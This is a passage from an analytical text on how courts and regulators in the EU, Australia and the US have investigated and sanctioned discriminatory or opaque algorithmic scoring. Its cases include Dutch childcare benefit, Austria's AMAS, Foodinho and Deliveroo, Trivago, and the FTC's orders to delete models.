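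Once a score counts as a decision, the people it affects have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define this phrase. The Court of Justice interpreted it in a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic of its check. The company appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court held that it had neither given that information nor properly explained why it could not. The judgment was enforceable, so the customer asked the Vienna city administration to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that the company had already done enough, although the company had supplied nothing more. The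 customer went to court again, and the Vienna court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

An authority had investigated and issued an order, and a court had upheld the order's substance, but the customer still had no explanation. Nobody had settled what counts as a sufficient explanation, so an enforcement official had little to measure the company's reply against.

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this duty, nor does a detailed account of every step in the algorithm, which most people could not understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

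The Finnish case shows why this is a good test. If Svea had been required to tell its customer that he would have got the credit as a woman, or as a Swedish speaker, he would have had proof of discrimination in one letter, without the ombudsman's year of investigation.

It also has two weaknesses, which the same case shows. More than one change would have altered the result, and a company will prefer to mention the least embarrassing one. Svea could truthfully have told the man that he would have passed if he had been 51, without mentioning the others. An authority that checks such explanations should therefore ask for every change that would have reversed the refusal on its own.

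The other weakness concerns proxies. Suppose a lender drops sex from its model and scores people on where they shop instead. A rejected man learns that he would have passed with a different shopping history, which sounds harmless. He cannot tell from his own data that the preferred shops have mostly female customers. Like Anna in the insurance example, he would need an equality body to get the figures on other applicants.

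The Court also held that trade secrets, which both Svea and SCHUFA had invoked, don't by themselves entitle a company to refuse an explanation. The company must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right of access in that case. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance.

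That takes the decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy, but it also relies on the authority to understand the scoring model it receives. An authority could work through a points table like Svea's in an afternoon, but it would need a specialist for a model with several hundred interacting variables, and even the company's own engineers may disagree about why that model turned a given person down.

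### Finnish lenders in 2026

Finland tried to remove lenders' best excuse, that they couldn't see an applicant's finances, by setting up a positive credit register of people's income and existing loans. The older credit data file mainly recorded missed payments. While the government was preparing the law in 2021, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (Yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutettu, 2021) welcomed the prospect that the register would make lenders less dependent on discriminatory criteria. The Ombudsman wanted the explanatory notes to the consumer credit rules to refer expressly to direct and indirect discrimination, and warned that indirect discrimination would need more attention as lenders adopted AI.

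In 2025, the Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) examined how Finnish credit institutions and selected foreign ones assess applicants for unsecured consumer loans. It reported in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness*, published on 8 April 2026, that all of them used the register and used its income data appropriately. Some did not use the register's figures on outstanding loans, and some did not adequately verify the financial information applicants gave them. Overall, FIN-FSA thought their procedures met the requirements fairly well.

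Finland's new consumer credit rules, due to take effect in November 2026, require lenders to tell rejected applicants about the refusal without delay and, as a rule, to give the grounds in writing on request. Svea first told the man it rejected that it owed him no reason, a position that would be much harder to defend under these rules. Lenders must also generally keep the records of each assessment for five years after the loan falls due, which should help any authority that wants to reconstruct a decision.

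The tribunal still could not order compensation for victims when the ombudsman reported to parliament in 2026. In the report, *Yhdenvertaisuusvaltuutetun kertomus eduskunnalle 2026* (2026), the ombudsman asks for the tribunal to be given that power and for an administrative sanction.

The FIN-FSA's review also covered the issue the tribunal had decided eight years earlier. Some lenders had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality legislation and the ban on discrimination. The authority relied on the lenders' own replies and did not inspect the models, so this finding covers only lenders that admitted the omission. It required the lenders to correct the shortcomings and did not publish their names.

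## Benefit agencies, job centres and delivery platforms, 2019–2026

Finland's financial supervisor relied on what lenders told it about their scoring models, whereas data protection authorities can demand documents and inspect systems. The Dutch and Italian authorities used these powers against a tax office and two food delivery companies. The Austrian authority banned a scoring system at the public employment service before it became compulsory.

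### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

Toeslagen, a department of the Dutch tax administration, pays childcare benefit, checks claims and recovers money it thinks it should not have paid. During the 2010s it wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip in April 2017 that Toeslagen might be using applicants' dual nationality, and it opened an investigation on its own initiative. According to the authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister, the head of the tax administration assured it in July 2017 that Toeslagen held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The first assurance was wrong and the second incomplete, but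 Toeslagen's director did not admit this until April 2019.

The authority sent further questions in July 2019, extended the deadline three times and issued a formal demand in September. In *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, a report by the tax news service Nextens, the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complains that the tax administration misled his staff several times. The authority had strong legal powers but lost 21 months because it accepted an answer by letter.

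The authority learned more from Toeslagen's documents than from its answers. Toeslagen staff searched their databases whenever something suggested organised fraud, such as a string of logins for different people from one internet address. The authority demanded these searches and the staff's summaries of them. Staff had run 213 searches between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, and had requested nationality data in every one. Toeslagen argued that a group with a shared nationality could point to organised abuse, but the authority found nothing in the searches or summaries to support this. In two cases from 2014, staff had requested information on everyone of one nationality who had applied for benefits in a given period. They found 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian citizens who had claimed childcare benefit, some of whom may also have been Dutch.

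Nationality was also an input to a risk model. Each month a self-learning algorithm scored all claims on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate how likely each was to contain an error. An official checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

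Since nationality was an input, the authority did not need to compare the selection rates of Dutch and foreign parents. It was enough that being foreign could raise the score in combination with other indicators. But the authority gave no figure for how many of the roughly 3,000 claims the model selected in that period would not have been checked if the applicant had been Dutch. Toeslagen could have found out by rerunning the old claims through the model with that one entry changed, as Collier did for a single candidate at St George's.

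The authority objected that the indicator was unnecessary. A foreigner living lawfully in the Netherlands can be entitled to the benefit, so an indicator combining nationality with residence status would have been more precise. This argument has a weakness. It concerns who is entitled to the benefit, whereas Toeslagen used the indicator to predict errors of any kind, and a good predictor need not be a condition of entitlement. Toeslagen could have answered with statistics showing that foreign applicants made more mistakes. It had added the indicator because of what it had seen in earlier checks, but the minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis. The authority therefore never had to decide whether accurate statistics would have justified it, the question on which Svea and the Finnish tribunal disagreed.

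The authority's other objection was discrimination. The EU's race directive leaves out nationality, so it would have been hard to use. The authority relied on the GDPR's requirement that organisations process personal data fairly. In its view, processing that breaks a general ban on discrimination, such as the one in the Dutch constitution, can't be fair. It asked whether Toeslagen had treated comparable applicants differently, whether this put some at a disadvantage and whether there was an objective justification. A higher chance of a manual check counted as a disadvantage, so the authority did not have to trace what happened to any particular family.

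### The fines and the harm

On 25 November 2021 the authority fined the minister €2.75 million: €1 million for the risk model, €1 million for the fraud searches and €750,000 for keeping unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister accepted the findings, and the junior finance minister confirmed in a letter to parliament that she had endorsed them when the investigation ended in 2020 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

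The authority thought that hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million, had been affected to some degree. The unnecessary use of applicants' nationality had put them at greater risk of being wrongly labelled fraudsters, and some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The fine equalled the debts of about 92 households owing €30,000 each. The money stayed within the state, because one government body fined a minister and passed the fine to another for collection.

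Two rules kept the fine low. The authority could punish only conduct from 2016 onwards, when it gained the power to fine, although the searches had begun in 2013. Its own fining policy also set a band of €300,000 to €750,000 for this type of breach. It moved the two discriminatory practices up to the next band and fined each at the top of that band, €1 million, which is a twentieth of the €20 million that the GDPR allows.

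Much of the damage came after Toeslagen had chosen someone to check, when it demanded back the full benefit over small mistakes or missing papers. A larger fine would not have undone this harm, because the data protection authority could punish the misuse of nationality data but had no power to cancel the debts.

A second fine, of €3.7 million, concerned a fraud blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, although it is sometimes attributed to the same risk model. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), tax staff recorded proven and suspected fraud in the blacklist and consulted it when assessing tax returns and benefit claims and when building risk models. It held more than 540,000 entries on over 270,000 people, including hundreds of minors. Some of the data were wrong or out of date, and staff kept them for too long. By early 2022 the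 tax administration had written to about 200,000 of the people listed, but only about half of them had learned why they were on the list.

Both fines were for practices that had already stopped. Toeslagen had removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and from its searches in 2019, and the tax administration had shut down the blacklist in February 2020. We therefore cannot tell from either decision whether a Dutch public body would obey an order to switch off a system it still wanted to use.

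The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has continued to supervise the tax administration more closely. The Ministerie van Financiën's memo *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that in August 2025 the authority asked for a plan to test the administration's selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR and other rules. On 24 March 2026 the authority followed up with *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a reassessment of how the administration organises its privacy work.

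The 2025 request concerns whether selecting someone for a check can itself be an automated decision, a question the fines had not addressed. In an annex, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens required that such selections have no significant consequences for people until someone has meaningfully intervened, and that people be able to find out about the selections. A tax office that stopped paying a family as soon as the computer flagged their claim would not meet these conditions, even if an official later reviewed the file carefully.

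Similar disputes about benefit scoring arose in Sweden and France, but there journalists and campaign groups, rather than regulators, took the lead. In November 2024 Swedish and international journalists reported that the Social Insurance Agency's model for checking claims by parents of sick children selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. In France, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État in October 2024 to stop the family allowance fund from scoring households to choose whom to inspect. Campaigners had obtained the code of older versions, in which a low income or unemployment raised the score. This made the French system easier to challenge than the Swedish one, where critics had to infer bias from the results. But poverty is not a ground of discrimination in EU equality law, so critics also have to show that the score harms a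 protected group, such as disabled people or single mothers.

### The Austrian job centre score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, used a model to sort people for help, rather than to select them for checks as the Dutch model did. The AMS began work on the system, AMAS, in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) describes AMAS as part of a wider shift by public administrations to automated systems in search of efficiency and objectivity.

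AMAS estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health limitations, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. It left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing. The result put the jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and the AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the medium group. An adviser was to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final choice of group. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this.

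Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, examined the system on its own initiative and banned it on 16 August 2020, with effect from the planned starting date, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued mainly that a public body needs a specific law for this kind of profiling. It also thought that Article 22 applied, because advisers might in some cases simply adopt the score. The AMS had told advisers that they made the final decision, but only in internal guidelines that the authority considered neither binding nor open to review.

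The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before the starting date. It held that the employment service statute already allowed the AMS to assess jobseekers with these data, and that a computer's assessment needed no separate permission. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The court thought the case did not cover whether busy advisers would copy the score, since that was a question of how the AMS ran the system.

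The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the EU Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA and decided two weeks later, on 21 December (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). It rejected the authority's main argument, holding that finding people work is a public task, that the statute lists the data the AMS may use for it, and that the law does not have to describe every method of processing them. But the court accepted that Article 22 might apply even though the adviser has the last word. Calculating the score is already an automated decision if the score largely determines the jobseeker's group and this significantly affects them. The AMS's training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but they did not rule out that it was decisive.

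On that reading, AMAS would be illegal unless a legal rule clearly allowed such decisions and protected jobseekers, and the court found no such rule in the statute. But it did not restore the ban, because the lower court had never established how advisers would use the score or how much weight other factors would have. It sent the case back to the lower court and required an oral hearing. More than three years after the ban, the courts had still not answered the main factual question.

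How often advisers overrule the AMAS score is weak evidence of whether they defer to it. If they accept it in 95 cases out of 100, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be right about as often as a good adviser. A fair test would give advisers the same files with and without the score. Suppose they choose the same group as AMAS for 70 files in 100 when they cannot see its result, and for 95 when they can. The score has then changed their choice in about 25 cases. A better test would secretly move some files into the wrong group to see whether advisers notice. The AMS could have run either test on old files before it made the system compulsory, and the Datenschutzbehörde could have asked for the results instead of guessing what advisers would do.

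The CNIL had the same difficulty with GAMIN in 1981, when it accepted that doctors made the final choice but feared they might trust the forms too much. The Austrian ruling at least makes the doctor's or adviser's actual behaviour relevant to the legal test. It does not make the scoring fair, and the case has centred on legal authority and human involvement rather than on whether a score that includes sex, age and care duties disadvantages women or older people in the allocation of support.

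### Foodinho and Deliveroo

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got closer to the workings of an algorithm than either of the others. Its inspectors visited Deliveroo on 19 and 20 June 2019, according to its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), and Foodinho on 16 and 17 July, according to its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021). Foodinho is the Italian delivery company of the Spanish group Glovo, which owns the platform. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases, but the Spanish authority agreed in November 2019 that the Garante could handle this one because it concerned riders working only in Italy.

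Foodinho's "excellence system" scored riders and let those with higher scores book their working hours first. A separate algorithm, Jarvis, allocated the orders. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, an English summary of its June 2021 decision, explains that Foodinho could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 but had not given riders the required safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision. The company had also told riders nothing about the scoring, had not carried out an impact assessment, and had disclosed only part of how its algorithms worked.

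The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to test regularly whether its algorithms' results were fair and accurate. Foodinho also had to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback, and check for this again whenever it changed how feedback affected the score. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* calls the decision the first of its kind on the algorithmic management of gig workers. In July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. JD Supra reports that Deliveroo had also been unclear about how it assigned orders and shifts, and was likewise ordered to test its algorithms' results periodically.

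These orders made the companies responsible for finding bias. This makes sense because a company has the data and can repeat the test after each update, whereas an inspector may see the system for two days every few years. But a company that finds bias in its own score has an incentive to explain it away, or to choose a test that the score will pass. The Garante did not specify in these orders which groups to compare or how large a gap would be acceptable.

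### The Bologna ruling

A court in Bologna had already ruled against Deliveroo on 31 December 2020, in a case brought by trade unions. Deliveroo's booking system ranked riders partly by reliability, and riders who missed a booked session without cancelling in good time could lose priority. The system did not consider why a rider had missed a session, so striking riders could lose priority too. The court held that this apparently neutral rule indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in union action, and awarded the unions €50,000. Nardocci (2021) describes the ruling as the first time an Italian court had condemned such a platform for operating in a discriminatory way, and sees the Garante's two decisions as taking the same approach.

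The court did not need the source code, because riders knew the rule from using the app and from what the company told them, and the unions could explain whom it would hurt. Once this evidence suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to show that there was none, and its failure to fully disclose how it calculated the ranking weakened its defence. A data protection authority has to get the same information through cooperation or compulsion, so secrecy hinders it more than it hinders a claimant who already has enough evidence to shift the burden of proof.

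But the method only works on rules that outsiders can see. The unions could not have known, for example, how heavily one customer's complaint counted against a rider in Florence, because finding out required access to the system.

### Inside Glovo's system

In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Foodinho rider, died after a road accident while making a delivery in Florence. Foodinho then sent an automatic message about the deactivation of his account. Press reports of this prompted the Garante to open a second case, which also drew on a report by a group of computer experts (QuotidianoPiù, 2024). The Garante delegated the first inspections to a specialist unit of Italy's financial police. Investigators spent six days at the company between December 2022 and July 2023, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes their work in unusual detail.

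The inspectors had company staff log in and open the screens and databases. Galassi's account was marked "disabled" with the reason "other", because the menu of reasons did not include death. Foodinho explained that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent the message by mistake. It also argued that the GDPR did not apply, since the rider was already dead. A search showed that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and recorded 53,861 blocked accounts, far more than the 36,545 riders who had delivered at least one order since January of that year.

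The investigators also obtained the formula for the excellence score, which Foodinho based on a rider's last 28 days of use. These were the weights it applied in Florence:

| Factor | Weight | How Foodinho measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45% | Orders delivered |
| Customer rating | 33% | Feedback from customers |
| High-demand hours | 17% | Share of the busiest hours worked, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings |
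| No-shows | 5% | Booked hours for which the rider did not check in |

Foodinho rescaled each factor so that the lowest value among riders in the city became 0 and the highest became 5. If customer ratings ran from 4 to 5, a rider rated 4.5 would get 2.5, and one rated 4 would get 0 despite being rated quite well. At a weight of 33%, that rider would be 1.65 points behind the best-rated one on a five-point scale. Foodinho then rescaled the total in the same way and gave more weight to recent days.

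If some customers mark foreign riders down slightly, the rescaling can turn a difference of a few tenths into a large loss, which pushes those riders towards the back of the queue for working hours. With fewer hours they deliver fewer orders, and the number of orders counts for 45% of the next score. Riders who look after children at the weekend can also fall behind, because someone who never works the busiest hours can score 0.85 points less than a colleague who works all of them.

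None of this proves that Foodinho discriminated. The weights would be much less useful without the riders' records, but with both, an authority or an equality body could calculate how much each factor disadvantages women or foreign riders, as the insurer's records made possible in Anna's case.

While checking which data passed between the riders' app and Glovo's servers, the investigators found a value called "rating". Staff first said they did not know what it meant, then that the excellence score used it, and later that the app's value was left over from an old version and had been fixed at 4.5 for every rider since 2021. The investigators queried the server with an employee's credentials and got 4.5. A separate table contained real ratings based on customers' feedback. The system still calculated these for Italian riders, although Foodinho said the system used them only in countries with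 a different booking model.

A written questionnaire would not have revealed Foodinho's fixed rating, because the people who would have answered it did not know the rating existed. The Garante treated their ignorance as serious negligence, because a company that uses complex technology to manage people has to check what that technology does. Foodinho removed the rating in January 2024.

Foodinho claimed that people meaningfully supervised the excellence score, pointing out that staff had often added places to working slots by hand. This is a poor argument because adding places helps riders further down the list but does not involve checking whether a particular rider's score is right. The Garante again found that the company had breached its duty to provide safeguards for automated decisions.

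### The court challenge and the second fine

Foodinho had contested the 2021 fine in court, and won at first. Resta (2023), in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, explains that a Milan court annulled the fine in 2022 because €2.6 million was 7.29% of the company's annual turnover, above the GDPR's 4% limit. That implies a turnover of about €36 million and, on the court's reading, a maximum fine of about €1.4 million. The court annulled the fine rather than reducing it because it believed it had no power to reduce it.

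The lower court misread the rule. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the GDPR caps fines at a fixed €20 million rather than a percentage of turnover. On 22 September 2023 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, corrected the error and sent the case back. It also held that judges may reduce such fines, and that the Garante could act against Foodinho if the company decided independently how to use its own riders' data.

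The inspections for the second case therefore took place while the Milan judgment still stood, which may help to explain why Foodinho had done so little. Its lawyers called the new case a photocopy of the old one and asked the Garante to suspend it until the courts had finished. The Garante refused and treated the 2021 decision as an aggravating factor, because Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data.

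On 13 November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho €5 million. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency for working conditions, notes that the standard message Foodinho sent to riders when it blocked or deactivated their accounts did not tell them they could contest the decision, and that the company collected riders' locations when they were not working. The Garante banned Foodinho from using facial recognition on riders and ordered it to delete the biometric data within 30 days. It repeated most of its 2021 orders and gave Foodinho 60 days to start testing the algorithms' results for errors and another 90 to finish. Foodinho also had to train the staff who review automated decisions and leave them free to ignore the algorithm's result.

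The second decision seems to have been easier to enforce. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho said it would not contest the orders and would pay a reduced fine. Italian law halves a fine if the company settles in time, which would make this one €2.5 million, or about €68 per active rider and slightly less than the original 2021 fine. Foodinho asked for more time to make the technical changes, and the Garante gave it another 90 days. This moved the deadline for testing the algorithms to around mid-2025, four years after the Garante first ordered the tests.

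## Consumer agencies and orders to delete models, 2018–2026

The Garante's case against Foodinho depended on how the company handled riders' data, but consumer agencies can start from what a company tells its customers. If its software doesn't do what its adverts promise, the agency only has to prove the mismatch. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) used this approach against the hotel comparison site Trivago. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also began with broken promises, but went on to make companies destroy the models they had built.

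### Trivago's green price

Trivago told Australians in television adverts that its site made it easy to find the ideal hotel "for the best price". For each hotel the site showed one offer in large green type, three smaller offers beside it and the rest behind a "More Deals" button. Booking sites set, by bidding, the fee they paid Trivago each time a user clicked on their offer, even if the user booked nothing. These fees were Trivago's main source of income.

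The ACCC sued in August 2018, alleging that Trivago chose the green offer mainly by the size of the fee. Trivago replied that price mattered more. Each side hired a computer scientist, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) sets out their findings. They worked from the company's code, its written descriptions and its data on four cities for three dates. The algorithm scored each offer, mostly on its price and bid, and put the highest-scoring offer in the green position. Offers with bids below a confidential minimum never appeared on the site.

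The experts agreed that the green offer was more expensive than the cheapest one in 66.8% of listings. That figure overstates the problem, because about 45% of those more expensive offers cost less than 1% extra, or under A$2 on a A$200 room. In about 11% of all listings, though, the green offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest.

The experts in the ACCC's case against Trivago disagreed about how much the bids mattered. Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a second model to predict which offer would win the green position. In that model, the bid had a relative importance of 53–59% and the price about 1%. Parkes, Trivago's expert, varied the inputs to Trivago's own formula and recorded how the winner changed. By his method, the price had a relative importance of 46–60% and the bid 34–45%.

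Both results were sound because they addressed different questions. Parkes compared the site to the flats in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. Someone modelling which of those flats find tenants would conclude that daylight matters and rent doesn't, but a landlord who doubled the rent would struggle to find a tenant. Similarly, a booking site needed a competitive price to have any chance of the green position, but the bid often decided between offers at similar prices. If a regulator asks which factor "matters most", an honest expert could therefore name either the price or the bid.

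Justice Mark Moshinsky did not have to choose between the methods because the bid was very significant under either one. When the green offer was not the cheapest, its bid was higher than the cheapest offer's bid 95.9% of the time.

Trivago also argued that a high bid was a sign of a good offer. Parkes compared 85 pairs of offers and found that the green ones tended to have better extras, such as free cancellation or breakfast. He inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers. The judge rejected this because neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids and Parkes had not put a value on the extras. Trivago weakened its case further by calling none of its own staff as witnesses. The formula adjusted bids by a "landing page score", and the judge would not accept the company's account of that score without proof.

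Trivago lost its appeal, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. RNZ (2022) reports that nearly 93% of clicks went to the green offer. The New Daily (2022) reports that Trivago's conduct cost Australian users about A$30 million, that the judge found the conduct intentional, and that nobody had compensated the users. The penalty was less than the roughly A$58 million in fees Trivago had earned from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. But Trivago would have earned some of those fees anyway by showing the cheapest offer, and the judge put the penalty at many times the profit from the misconduct.

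The court also prohibited Trivago from presenting the green offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it was not. It did not order changes to the algorithm, so Trivago could keep ranking hotels by fees as long as it did not mislead people about the ranking.

### Everalbum and the first deletion orders

The FTC can act against misleading claims, and against "unfair" practices even when a company has promised nothing, but it has had trouble with its unfairness power before. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the proposal, and Congress cut back the agency's powers. Congress later wrote the "substantial injury" test for unfairness into the statute, so it's not surprising that the FTC first relied on the safer charge of deception in its cases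 about models.

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature to its photo storage app, Ever, that grouped photos by face and was on by default. The FTC alleged that from July 2018 the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. Until April 2019 the statement was true only for users in three US states and the EU. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition, including a service it sold to businesses.

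Both FTC charges alleged misrepresentation. The agency did not argue that training a model on customers' photos was illegal in itself, so a company that had disclosed its practices in its terms of service might have kept its model.

The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos of deactivated users and the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) of users who had not expressly consented. It also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). This last requirement was the broadest, covering even models trained mostly on faces from public datasets.

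The FTC's 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, although the Washington Legal Foundation thought the Everalbum order appeared to be the first of its kind. Cambridge Analytica had collapsed by the time of its order, while Everalbum still had a product that its order could affect.

According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, reasoned that the agency routinely made companies give up money they had earned by deception. She wanted to apply the same principle to data, so that a violator would lose both the data and the algorithms built from it. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order a "course correction". According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, he was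 referring to earlier settlements that let companies keep what they had built, such as one with Google and YouTube over children's data.

The idea of ordering companies to delete models gained weight in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC could not recover money under the provision it had long used to do so. The agency made the Everalbum order final shortly afterward. The five commissioners, three of them Republicans, had accepted the settlement unanimously.

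The next case, against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), had a stronger legal basis. The company offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* describes a 2022 settlement under the children's online privacy rule, which requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting a child's data. Companies can be fined for a first violation of that rule, and WW paid $1.5 million. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW also had 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, and had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

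### Rite Aid's false matches

In December 2023 the FTC used its unfairness power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020 the company ran face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Staff built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from blurry images, and the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". When the system found a match, it alerted employees on their phones. Most entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

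The complaint, FTC (2023), contains a lot of evidence from the company's own records:

- Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts in shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist.
- One entry produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops within five days.
- An image from the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of them came from in or near Los Angeles.
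- Staff recorded thousands of false matches, although they recorded no outcome at all for about two thirds of alerts.

According to the complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair".

The complaint gives strong evidence of a racial disparity in where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. The company's preference for "urban" sites explains some of this, but customers in the other areas still faced more surveillance.

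The evidence on error rates is less direct. The FTC had no false-match rate by race because Rite Aid had never measured one. The agency relied on confidence scores, the system's own estimates of how likely a match was to be correct. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, and alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mostly white areas. So were alerts for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it concerns neighbourhoods and first names, and the complaint does not state how much higher the error rate was for any group. Rite Aid's failure to keep records, one of the charges against it, also kept the FTC from proving the size of the disparity.

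On unfairness, the complaint alleged that customers suffered humiliation, could not buy medicines they needed and risked wrongful arrest. It also alleged that they could hardly avoid these harms, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and instructed staff not to reveal them. It asserted in a single sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. At trial, Rite Aid would probably have produced figures on stolen goods, but it settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

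The FTC also used the charge of unfairness to address discrimination, which would normally fall to an equality body. The FTC enforces no general ban on race discrimination, and American agencies for employment and housing have their own statutes. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC described the Rite Aid case as its first action on the allegedly discriminatory use of facial recognition.

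### What Rite Aid had to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. Within 45 days the company had to destroy the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part". Within 60 days it had to identify every third party that had received such material, tell them to delete it and ask for written confirmation. This requirement did not cover government bodies, so the police could keep images that Rite Aid had given them.

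After the ban, Rite Aid could use face recognition or any similar biometric system only if it tested the system before use and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its shops, and measured whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability. It also had to record whether each alert was correct and what staff did about it. Every month it had to remove images that had caused two or more false alerts. The company had to notify people on the watchlist in writing, with exceptions for safety, and answer their complaints. It had to switch the system off if it had reason to believe that errors could seriously harm people and it could not promptly fix the problem.

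These conditions are much more specific than the Garante's orders to Foodinho and Deliveroo, which told the companies to test for bias without specifying which groups to compare. The Record reports that Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order "a baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme. But Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it paid no fine, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes. It went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last shops that October, long before the ban was due to end, so we will not learn whether it could have met the conditions.

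The part of the order about models was probably the least important. The ban and the destruction of the watchlist both mattered. Rite Aid had bought its technology from two vendors, and the harm came from bad images, untrained staff and untested cameras. The complaint does not allege that anyone had trained a valuable model on customers' faces, as Everalbum had.

| Company | Charge | Models to destroy | Evidence of deletion |
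|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Deception about face recognition and deleted accounts | Any built even partly with users' faces | A compliance report after one year, which the FTC promised to publish |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data without parents' consent | Any built even partly with the children's data | A sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfair use of face recognition; breach of a 2010 data security order | Any derived even partly from the system's photos and videos | A sworn statement, plus replies from third parties |

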